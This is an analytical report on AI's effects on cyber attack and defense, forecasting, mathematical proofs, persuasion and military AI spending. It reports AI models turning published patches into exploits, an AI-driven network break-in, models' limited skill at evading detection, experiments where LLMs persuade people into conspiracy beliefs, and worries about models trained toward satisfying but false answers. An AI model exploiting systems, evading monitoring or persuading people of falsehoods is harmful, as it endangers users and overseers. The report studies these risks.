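Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a maintainer search it separately, and each has the same chance of finding any given flaw. The attacker can use a flaw only if the maintainer hasn't found it too. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker finds ten, of which the maintainer has probably found one, leaving nine. If each finds half, about 25 are left. But if each finds 90%, the maintainer has probably found about 81 of the attacker's 90, so the number left falls back to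 about nine.

This assumes that the maintainer fixes every flaw immediately and that every user installs the fix. If *p* is the share of flaws that each side finds, and *s* is the share of the maintainer's discoveries that get fixed and installed, then

usable flaws = 100 × *p* × (1 − *s* × *p*).

| Share that each side finds | Usable flaws if all discoveries get fixed | Usable flaws if half get fixed |
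|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In the last column, the defender never gets its advantage. The number of usable flaws starts to fall only when *p* passes 1/(2*s*), which never happens if *s* is a half or less. Better AI then keeps helping the attacker, even though both sides have it. Open-source maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, far below a half, but many of those reports were probably recent, so the share should rise.

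The example leaves out several things. Two people with similar models will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a maintainer who searches first and fixes quickly. Programmers also keep adding code with new flaws. An attacker may need only one flaw, or several that work together.

The quick testing that CSET describes helps both attackers and defenders. Attackers can use it to improve fast, while maintainers can run the same tests before they release a program, so users are never exposed to the flaws the tests catch. But repairs are harder to check than exploits, because a repair must stop the attack without breaking anything that users rely on.

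Mozilla is the best example for those who think defenders will benefit first. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders finally have a chance to win decisively, after years in which they could only hope to make attacks expensive. But few organizations are as well placed as Mozilla, which has a security team, controls its own code and can send updates to its users.

### Organizations that patch slowly

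*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) looks at organizations at the other extreme, which use old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. Many have escaped harm because they weren't worth attacking.

Suppose breaking into a small clinic would earn a criminal $2,000 but take $5,000 of skilled work. The clinic is safe even with poor security. If AI cuts the cost to $50, about what each successful break-in cost in the campaign of September 2026, the criminal makes $1,950, and the clinic becomes a good target even though nothing about it has changed.

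The paper also argues that AI will let attackers strike sooner after a flaw becomes known. When a company publishes a fix, an attacker can work out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. In RAND's older data, experts took a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into an exploit, so an organization that installed fixes after 30 days was exposed for about eight days. If AI needs one day, the same organization would be exposed for 29 days, and one that installs fixes after a week, which used to be quick enough, would be exposed for six. Slow organizations therefore can't make themselves safe by copying what careful ones do today.

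Experiments suggest that one day is realistic for some flaws. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits for eight of the flaws. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

Attackers can sometimes exploit a flaw before even the most careful users can install the fix. Firefox's developers publish fixes in its public code before they ship the version that contains them. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn these fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The attack required only one click from the user. Although Mozilla found and fixed flaws exceptionally fast, the delay before shipping the fixes still left its users exposed.

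Anthropic has responded by shortening the time maintainers have to fix a flaw before Anthropic makes it public. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives them 30 days instead of 90 for serious flaws, and 45 days for other flaws, starting with flaws reported on January 1, 2027. Anthropic says different people now find the same flaw more often, so a flaw is unlikely to stay private for three months.

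The value of a shorter deadline depends on how often outsiders find the same flaw before it is published. At the rate in RAND's old data, 5.7% a year, they would find it within 90 days only about 1.5% of the time. At a hypothetical rate of 10% a month, they would find it within 90 days 27% of the time and within 30 days 10% of the time. But if a maintainer misses the deadline, the details become public while users are still unprotected. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so a maintainer with one flaw could typically meet a 30-day deadline, but a volunteer who receives 20 at once might not.

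Installing updates quickly is also risky, because an update can break a working system. If a hospital installs 200 updates a year and each has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage, it should expect one outage a year. If AI leads software makers to issue five times as many updates, the hospital should expect five outages, or more if its staff also test less to save time. One release from Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner that makes security products, contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

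Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the NSA and other large organizations had a series of outages in November 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that there was no evidence of a cyberattack or a common cause. However, the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. This is only one case, but it shows that even an agency full of security experts can damage its own systems by patching quickly.

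### What limits attackers in practice

Maschmeyer (2026) argues in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* that AI will help defenders more than attackers. After breaking in, an attacker still has to do something useful without getting caught, which takes deception. AI is better suited to detecting attackers, because it is good at recognizing patterns in large amounts of data but poor at being original or sly. It therefore makes attackers more efficient without making them much more effective. Maschmeyer expects the defender's advantage to be largest when the stakes are highest, because large organizations have the most data for AI to search and only subtle attackers can get past them.

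Several cases fit this argument. The Chinese campaign that used Claude Code in 2025 relied almost entirely on well-known tools, which a good security team can recognize, and it failed against most of its targets. In early 2026 a small group used AI to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, but needed more than 1,000 prompts to guide the models. A month earlier, another group had stolen over 15 times as much from the same government without AI.

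Maschmeyer's later essay for the Irregular Warfare Initiative adds the example of the break-in at Hugging Face. The OpenAI model carried out 17,600 actions in four days, far more than any human team could manage. That much activity was easy to notice, and Hugging Face's own AI agents soon detected it.

Maschmeyer's claim that AI lacks originality now looks doubtful, since OpenAI's Astra models went beyond known techniques on AISI's hardest network. The claim about deception is better supported, because GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. If models improve at this, most of Maschmeyer's argument for a defensive advantage will fail.

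Maschmeyer also expects poorly defended organizations to suffer more crime, and warns that attackers may win anyway if patching remains slow. *Uplifted Attackers* reaches much the same conclusion about these organizations. Over the next year or two, therefore, large companies that own their code and watch their networks will probably benefit from AI before most attackers do, while clinics, small firms and volunteer projects are likely to be worse off until somebody else pays for their repairs.

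### How much of the spending is offensive

Spending can be classified as attack or defense by the same rule as flaws, according to what the buyer does with the result. Otherwise, Project Glasswing would count as mostly an attack program, because attackers could use the flaws it finds.

In a hypothetical country, companies spend $700 million training general models that happen to be good at hacking. Software makers spend $200 million using AI to find and fix flaws, and an intelligence agency spends $100 million finding flaws and keeping them secret for attacks. Only the agency's money is offensive. It makes up 10% of the total, but a third of the $300 million spent specifically on security or hacking. The $700 million counts as neither, because those companies wanted models that could write software, answer questions and do many other things.

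Some defensive spending will still help attackers, for example when they turn a published fix into an exploit. That affects who benefits first, but it doesn't make the maintainer's spending offensive. Money spent finding flaws that haven't been fixed is also defensive, though it hasn't protected anyone yet.

By this rule, none of the $104 million that Anthropic promised counts as offensive spending. Governments may spend a very different share on offense, but the American officials' estimate of 90% dates from 2017, which is too old to show how agencies divide their AI spending.

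## How useful is AI for finding and spreading reliable knowledge?

By the end of 2026, AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it could forecast events a few months ahead about as well as the best human forecasters. It was less reliable on ordinary questions about news and elections, and it could argue people into false beliefs as well as out of them. AI mostly does best where its answers are easiest to check, as the argument about ground truth predicts. But even answers that are easy to check may never reach the public. The owners of some of the best forecasting systems, for example, use them to trade.

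### Proofs

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard certain quantities are to calculate. For a square table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below them, the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. The number of products grows very fast with the size of the table, reaching about 2.4 billion billion for 20 rows. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps for a table that size. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

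Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, reported in a blog post that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Readers therefore don't have to trust the companies or their models. They still need to check that the theorem Lean verified is the one mathematicians care about, which they can do by reading only the definitions.

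Releasing these proofs was a public-knowledge use of very advanced AI. Arrow's argument implies that private firms will spend too little on such work, since nobody has to pay to use a theorem. The companies probably released them partly to advertise the models they sell. If so, they have more reason to work on famous problems than on useful but obscure ones.

AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude posted the proof in November, and it also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. Someone else announced a proof of the general version on the same day without using AI, so the public may not have learned the answer any sooner because of AI.

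Most scientific claims are harder to check than proofs because somebody has to do an experiment. Protein shapes are a partial exception. The organizers of a long-running competition ask for predictions of shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, then score them against the measurements. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did extremely well at this in 2020, and two years later the company released free predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists still have to test predictions for proteins that nobody has measured.

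### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. On Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events, a contract that pays $1 if something happens might cost 63 cents, which implies a chance of about 63%. Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* reports a study by Kalshi's own researchers, who found that the Brier score of these prices improved from about 0.09 three months before a market closed to 0.02 just before. The later forecasts were easier because there was less left to predict, so a fair contest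 has to give everyone the same questions at about the same time.

The forecasting website Metaculus does this by comparing AI systems, or bots, with ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. If *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened, then

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(*b* / *h*).

If the bots gave an event a 60% chance and the Pros gave it 75%, the bots would score about −22. If they agreed, the score would be zero. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply. Bots that gave a 1% chance to something the Pros put at 50% would score −391.

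### Are AI forecasters as good as the best people?

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament held from January to April 2026. The Pros had three days to answer each of 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes without seeing the Pros' forecasts, though they may have had more recent news than a Pro who answered early. Metaculus picked the ten bots for the team by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't make the team through luck on these 99.

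The table includes results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that happened, if the Pros had given it 70%.

| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | Bots' probability when Pros say 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
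| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The difference in 2026 was too small to tell from luck. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring, so the best individuals may still have a slight edge.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, compares AI with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its questions cover only events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, a model can't have seen the answers in training. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. By July 2026 several AI systems had probably caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters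 on ForecastBench*. One of them, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These questions often require judgment about one-off events. The benchmark's other questions come from databases of things like share prices.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, and the superforecasters made them largely alone, although they usually do better when they discuss questions in teams and update their answers. Models may also copy the market price, which ForecastBench shows to entrants. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

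*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how much the forecasters add to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did reliably better. With so many entries, a few will beat the market by luck, so Dominus required stronger evidence than usual. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to meeting that standard. Other people had singled out those two before the analysis, so it is fair to test them on their own by an easier standard. By that standard, both beat the market by about 0.02 on the Brier scale.

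The benchmark's scoring is a bit harsh, because it uses a market price ten days newer than the one entrants saw. But even against the older price, about three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than they would have by copying it, so most AI forecasters add nothing to a number that anyone can look up for free. The superforecasters saw the price too, so access to it didn't give AI an unfair advantage over them.

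AI forecasts would be most useful for questions that have no prediction market, such as those about cholera in a particular district. ForecastBench tests its own simple models with and without the market price. On its scale, always answering 50% scores 50 points and copying the market price scores about 71. They scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. These models lack the search tools that specialized systems use, so the best systems would presumably do better.

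Together, the two contests are good evidence that the best AI systems now match excellent human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The Metaculus result is the stronger evidence because its human forecasts are recent.

### Questions about what to do

A government usually wants to know what will happen if it takes a particular action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary forecasting questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and a better test is under way.

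Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Health ministries tend to chlorinate wells when they fear an outbreak, so the chance of cholera given that the ministry chlorinates may be high even though chlorine prevents cholera. The ministry needs to know what effect chlorinating would have, but it can never observe the same month with and without chlorine. Researchers at the institute are trying to overcome this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision, play on many times and compare the AI's causal forecasts with what happens.

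Forecasters have also struggled to predict AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. One surprise of that size proves little, since 5% events should happen one time in twenty. Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI every year, though some experts don't think there is a special problem with forecasting AI.

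### Who sees the forecasts

AI forecasts have become very cheap. Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, describes asking FutureSearch's system in July 2026 whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. A simpler FutureSearch pipeline costs about $0.60 per question, so forecasting all of the roughly 3,500 events open on Kalshi would cost about $2,100, which a small charity could afford.

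Nobody keeps a public count of how many of the best systems publish their forecasts and how many trade on them. The table lists five well-known systems.

| System | What outsiders can get | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | Forecasts entered in tournaments | Not known |
| Mantic | Tournament forecasts, an account of its training methods | Not known |
| Preseen | Tournament forecasts; the product was in a closed test in July 2026 | Founder reports turning $35 into $2 million |
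| FutureSearch | Forecasts that anyone can buy | Reports beating the stock market by 25% |
| AIA Forecaster | A technical report | Belongs to a hedge fund |

The founders themselves made the trading claims to Astral Codex Ten. Trading can also test a forecaster, and FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes using it this way. Mantic explains its methods in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, but it planned from the start to provide forecasts to businesses and governments, according to UKTN's *AI startup that ‘predicts’ world events emerges from stealth with £3m* (2025).

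Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025) built the AIA Forecaster at Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, and reported that it matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, notes that this test used two rounds of questions whose answers were already known, so a web search could give them away. The review puts such leaks at 1.65% of search results, so they probably didn't matter much, but Metaculus rightly gives more weight to forecasts made before the answers are known.

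At least two of the five systems have made trades, according to their owners, and a third belongs to a company whose business is trading. The true share may be higher, because a fund whose AI beats the market has good reason to stay out of tournaments and so wouldn't appear on any list. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) reports that hedge funds are testing models on Kalshi, but an economist it cites thinks that parlays, bets that combine several outcomes, account for most of the increase in institutional trading.

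Trading does give the public some information. When a bot buys a contract at 40 cents because it estimates that the event is 60% likely, it pushes up the price, and everybody can see the new price but not the reasons behind it. The public also gets prices mainly on questions that gamblers like, since roughly 90% of the money traded on Kalshi goes on sports, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything*.

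Tournaments make more of this knowledge public. Dominus could analyze more than 423,000 forecasts because ForecastBench publishes them. But people mostly get to read these forecasts after the event, when they can help judge the forecaster but are too late for planning. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the best open-source bot came 11th out of 173, so free software is not far behind.

### Answers about news and elections

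Many more people ask AI about past events than ask it to predict future ones. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Often the problem was missing or misleading sources, and only 20% of the answers had major errors of fact, such as invented details or outdated information. The tested models are now more than a year old, so these figures may be too high for late 2026.

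NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a newer test, in which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics before the American elections of November 2026. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude. Anthropic said that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

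At the overall error rate, a voter who asked three questions would have a 36% chance of getting at least one bad answer if errors were independent. These errors are odd because election offices publish their deadlines and polling places, and a model that can take over a company network can surely read a county website. The chatbots probably often didn't check, or relied on old pages. Developers could fix much of this by making the models check official sources every time, so the high error rate is better evidence of neglect by developers than of a limit on the models' ability.

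### Persuasion

Knowledge doesn't help much if nobody believes it, so it matters whether AI can also change minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The AI then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation with a randomly chosen group, and discussed an unrelated subject with the rest. In the first group, belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect remained two months later. A fact-checker who examined 128 of the AI's claims rated one misleading and none false.

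Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes AI persuasive on political issues. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 models about 707 issues. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and telling them to fill their answers with facts and evidence was also effective. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This may be because a model that has to produce 25 facts in support of one policy runs out of true ones.

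Costello and colleagues (2026) later tested lies more directly in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*. They had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief, and participants rated the version that promoted conspiracies more highly. A second, corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

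The last result is encouraging because it means honest AI can have an advantage in spreading the truth. But whether people encounter an honest AI depends on its developer and on whoever writes its instructions. A campaign spending money to win votes has no obvious reason to instruct its AI to be accurate.

### How better tools could make things worse

Forethought's two main worries concern tools that are much more capable than these. It calls the first *epistemic misalignment*, in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth and nobody can tell. For example, a developer might build a model to help philosophers clarify difficult concepts. Nobody can measure whether its explanations are right, so the developer trains it on how satisfied the philosophers are. Philosophers can be very satisfied with a mistaken explanation, so more training could make the model better at producing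 such mistakes. The persuasion experiments show a mild version of this, with errors that fact-checkers could catch.

Having a second AI check the first one's work may not catch its errors, because the second may share them. Forethought asks how to make such errors shrink from one round to the next instead of compounding. It gives the example of people deciding what rights to grant digital minds. They might hand the future to machines that feel nothing, or mistreat machines that do feel, and they might never find out that they were wrong.

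The other worry is *trust lock-in*, where an early tool keeps undeserved trust because people trust what many others use. Someone might deliberately build a fact-checking tool that looks neutral but favors a party. Forethought thinks a more likely case is a mediocre tool that arrives early and is designed, for commercial reasons, to promote itself and disparage its rivals. It considers this the main danger for tools that track misinformation. Careful editors have some advantage in building such tools today, but AI will let people build them with computing power, which careless or partisan people can also buy.

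Forecasting is safer on both counts, because a forecaster that becomes less accurate will start scoring worse than others, and anyone can read the scores. This doesn't apply to forecasts about 2060, which can't be scored until then.

### Who gets the best tools first

Lizka, one of the writers, started a forum discussion of Forethought's work, where a reader raised a different objection. Even perfectly accurate tools could be dangerous if a government got them first. An authoritarian government with much better strategic insight could work out how to make its power permanent. It wouldn't need to deceive anyone, and the public might never learn that the tools existed.

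Lizka agreed that who gets access matters as well as what the tools do. One reply in the discussion was that fairly wide access would help if the tools can expose their own misuse. Checking whether a plan would concentrate power is often easier than inventing one that does. If a ministry proposed a 900-page law, for example, opposition parties and newspapers could each have an AI look for clauses that weaken the courts. According to the same reply, though, this works only when plans are mostly visible, and it is hard to know what to look for when people hide their intentions well.

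The prediction markets offer some evidence for wide release. When Astral Codex Ten asked the founder who had made $2 million whether he could do it again, he said no, partly because other people with similar AIs had begun competing for the same money. His advantage lasted months, but a government's could last longer because, unlike a trader, it can forbid its rivals to use the tools.

Even when access is wide, it is also unequal, because some people can pay for more reasoning from their models. Metaculus compared eight models at ordinary and higher levels of reasoning, and the higher level did better every time. But adding more bots stopped helping at about ten, and in the summer a team of all 274 did much worse than the ten best. Money seems to buy somewhat better forecasts on short-term questions, but probably not enough for one side to forecast far better than everyone else. That could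 change if AI becomes much better than people.

Forethought proposes countering trust lock-in with open tools that outsiders can audit. An auditor would need to see how a tool reached its answer and how often its past answers were right. Groups without much money could concentrate on publishing such tests, which cost less than building the tools and would give richer developers a reason to improve theirs. Auditing deals well with tools that mislead the public but does little about secret ones, because outsiders don't know they exist.

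Keeping a forecasting model from the public therefore mostly benefits whoever has it, whereas delaying the release of a model that can hack can help defenders.

### Ability, investment and trust

AI that finds knowledge doesn't seem to be far behind AI that breaks into computers. Models matched expert forecasters in the same year that they took over AISI's hardest simulated network, and in mathematics they went well beyond what experts had managed. Models fall short mainly on questions that nobody can score soon, such as what effects a policy would have, which are the questions a public forecaster would most want to answer.

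Elsewhere the problem looks more like a lack of investment. Hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in the spring tournament, and Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers $175,000 a year in prizes. Hobbyists may do well because a bot's performance depends mostly on the general model it uses, so they need little money to compete. But their success also suggests that few well-funded teams are trying to build the best public forecaster. The mistakes about polling places are another sign of underinvestment, since any of the companies could afford to prevent them.

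People may also ignore good forecasts that they dislike, much as Finnveden warned. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with computer checks on data centers. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at. He may be right, given their record on questions about AI, but he noticed that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

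A health ministry can more easily trust a cholera forecast if it can look up how the last 200 turned out. It can't learn that from a hedge fund's profits or a good score on forecasting questions about Tesla. Somebody has to pay for those 200 forecasts before the ministry has a reason to use the next one.

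## Where do money and computing power go now?

Most AI money and computing power go to selling ordinary services and building the next models. Hacking and public knowledge each get a small share. Published figures can't show which of the two gets more from governments, because much of the spending on hacking is secret.

A government budget figure may be a request, a sum the legislature has approved, or money already spent. Suppose a ministry asks for $100 million for public forecasts, parliament approves $40 million, and the ministry signs contracts worth $25 million in the first year. News stories could accurately report any of the three. Most of the American military figures below are requests for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026.

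### Military hacking

US Cyber Command attacks and defends computer networks for the American armed forces. Its first dedicated budget line for AI was a $5 million request for fiscal 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). It asked for $138 million for 2027 and expects to need $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029, and $47 million in 2030. Those four years total $359 million, with nearly three-quarters of it in the first two.

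The increase looks larger than it is because the $5 million leaves out $250 million that Cyber Command received separately to expand its AI work. That money came from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law that Congress passed in July 2025.

The $138 million isn't all for offense, either. It covers four kinds of work:

- Intelligence work includes processing large datasets and tracking adversaries.
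- Offensive work includes choosing targets and planning operations faster, so that commanders have more options.
- Defensive work includes analyzing malicious software and responding sooner to threats.
- Shared work includes training staff, running models and giving people access to them at several levels of secrecy.

If offense received an equal quarter, it would get about $35 million.

Some U.S. government funding is openly for offensive hacking. The 2025 law also provided $1 billion for offensive cyber operations in the Indo-Pacific, though that money can pay for much besides AI. Forbes reported in November 2025 that Twenty, a Virginia startup that builds AI tools for attacking networks, had a Cyber Command contract worth up to $12.6 million and a Navy research contract worth $240,000.

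The wider military cyber budget is far larger. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports a request of nearly $20.5 billion for 2027, up 36% from about $15.1 billion the year before. Most of it, $12.1 billion, is for work such as securing weapons and networks. Another $7.7 billion is for cyberspace operations, and $633 million is for research and development. Cyber Command would receive $4.1 billion of the operations money, and other organizations, including the NSA, would share the rest.

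Even the $7.7 billion covers both attack and defense. It is about 38% of the total. Officials put offense's share at 90% in 2017, but their estimate covered the whole federal government and included espionage, so the two figures don't show that offense has shrunk.

Sources also report different totals. An earlier MeriTalk story on the same budget gave $11.3 billion for cyber-related activities and about $2.1 billion for Cyber Command. The Cyber Command figure includes only discretionary money, which Congress approves each year. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* explains that Cyber Command's money is split among several accounts and each military service makes its own request.

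HigherGov's *Cyber Operations Technology Support* lists a $903 million request for 2026 that covers cyber weapons, tools and infrastructure. The Department of Defense's *FY 2025 President's Budget* (2024) includes a project called "Cyber Weapons/Tools" under the same program, alongside sensors and data systems. These sources don't show how much of the $903 million would go to attack.

The intelligence agencies may spend more on AI for hacking than Cyber Command does. The government requested $81.9 billion for the national intelligence budget for fiscal 2026, but it keeps nearly all the details secret. If 1% of that went to AI for hacking, the agencies would spend $819 million on it, almost six times Cyber Command's AI request. The true share could be much lower or higher.

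### The 2026 cyber strategies

The seven-page cyber strategy that the White House released on March 6, 2026 gives some idea of what the government wants to buy. It promised incentives for private companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). The strategy had few practical details, and *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that much of the plan for carrying it out is classified.

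The Pentagon then worked on its own strategy, its first on the subject since 2023. Katherine Sutton, the official in charge of it, told Congress in April that a purely defensive posture was "no longer sufficient". Sutton (2026), in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, plainly stated the rivalry argument that countries that adopt AI first will have an advantage over those that follow quickly. She also wanted AI to take over lower-risk work so that skilled operators could focus on the hardest tasks.

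In September, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* reported that officials had previewed a strategy in which commanders would plan cyberattacks together with airstrikes and AI would have a prominent place. A contractor mentioned about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort in a job advertisement, without describing them. The NSA's deputy director also said that the agency wanted access to "all the models". An agency that gets a company's strongest model doesn't have to pay to develop one.

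In August, the administration had also moved to let vetted American companies carry out approved operations against foreign criminal groups. If those companies pay their own costs, some offensive spending will not appear in a government budget.

### Army agents

The military's best-documented AI agents are for defense. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with nearly a dozen people. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the group has since mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. The agents practice on an isolated system, people check their work and retrain them, and the Army gradually lets them operate on its real network. The commander said in October that no agent had yet strayed from its assigned work.

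A second program, Project Griffin, would have agents read data from the Army's network sensors and respond to intruders automatically. More than 100 companies or teams applied, and the Army narrowed the field to ten, then two. The Army wants a switch that stops pending actions within seconds and a way to undo what the agents have done.

Cost is also a concern, because AI companies usually charge by the token and an agent that reads sensor data all day could use an enormous number of them. In DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), an Army product manager warns companies not to follow an impressive pilot with an inflated bill.

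These programs don't show that the Army prefers defense. An officer can describe a defensive agent at a public conference without telling an enemy much, but describing an offensive one might help the target prepare.

### The Pentagon's larger AI budget

The biggest military AI figures have little to do with hacking. The 2027 request includes $58.5 billion for AI and for systems that connect commanders and weapons, according to MeriTalk. Of that, $46 billion is for a "sovereign AI arsenal", a multiyear project that would mainly build large-scale computing infrastructure.

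Other reports give smaller figures. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a request for supercomputers and the facilities to run them, and Defence Blog, a military news site, describes a new procurement line of $4.2 billion. Both amounts may be part of the $46 billion, so adding the three figures could count the same computers more than once.

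The label "AI" can also be misleading. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, but $9.4 billion of it, or 70%, was for aerial drones, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025).

Much of the 2027 money may never arrive. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* notes that the $46 billion is mandatory funding, so it wouldn't come from the annual spending bills. It is part of a $350 billion package set out in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The administration hoped to pass the package through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. By July, senior Republicans on the spending committees doubted that this would happen. Without the $46 billion,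 the $58.5 billion request would fall to $12.5 billion.

Lackey (2026) makes a similar argument about software in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. In early June, President Trump issued two directives telling the government to adopt AI faster. On June 24, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, including $67.1 billion for defense. The request set aside nothing for the AI software that the directives required. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no breakdown.

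Military commands mostly pay for such software from the same accounts as training and maintenance, and the war with Iran had drained those accounts. Lackey cites an estimate that the war cost an extra $34 billion to $42 billion. The war was therefore taking money away from new software, even though rivalry may lead governments to want military technology sooner.

Lackey acknowledges that his company, Onebrief, sells military planning software, so it would benefit from the dedicated funding he recommends. Even without that funding, commands can buy AI if they cut something else. His argument is good evidence that an ambitious directive can arrive without money, but it concerns planning tools and provides little evidence about whether offensive hacking is short of funds.

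### Protecting networks

An official told DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026) that NATO's yearly spending on cyberdefense has risen tenfold (*NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says*). The increase started from a low base, since InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026) reports that spending went from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. That could be a rise from $20 million to $200 million, or from $80 million to $800 million.

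These sums are probably for NATO's own systems, not those of its 32 members, since the American military alone wants $12.1 billion for security. NATO is also working with OpenAI to find flaws in its software.

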